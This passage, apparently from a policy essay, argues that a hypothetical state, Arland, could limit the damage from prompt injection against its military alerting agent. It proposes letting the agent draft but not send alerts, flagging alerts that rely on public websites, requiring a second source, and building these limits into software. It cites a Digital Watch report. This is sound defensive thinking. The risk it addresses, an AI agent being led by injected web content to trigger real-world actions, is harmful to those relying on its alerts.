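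A state can limit its own agents without an agreement with a rival. Developers are already designing systems that restrict the damage from a successful injection, according to Digital Watch's *AI agents face growing prompt injection risks*. Arland could have let its agent draft alerts but not send them, marked every alert that relied on a public website, and required a second source before any ship moved. These rules would delay a response by a few minutes on an ordinary night. Commanders might be tempted to drop them in a crisis to save time, so Arland would need to build them into the software beforehand.
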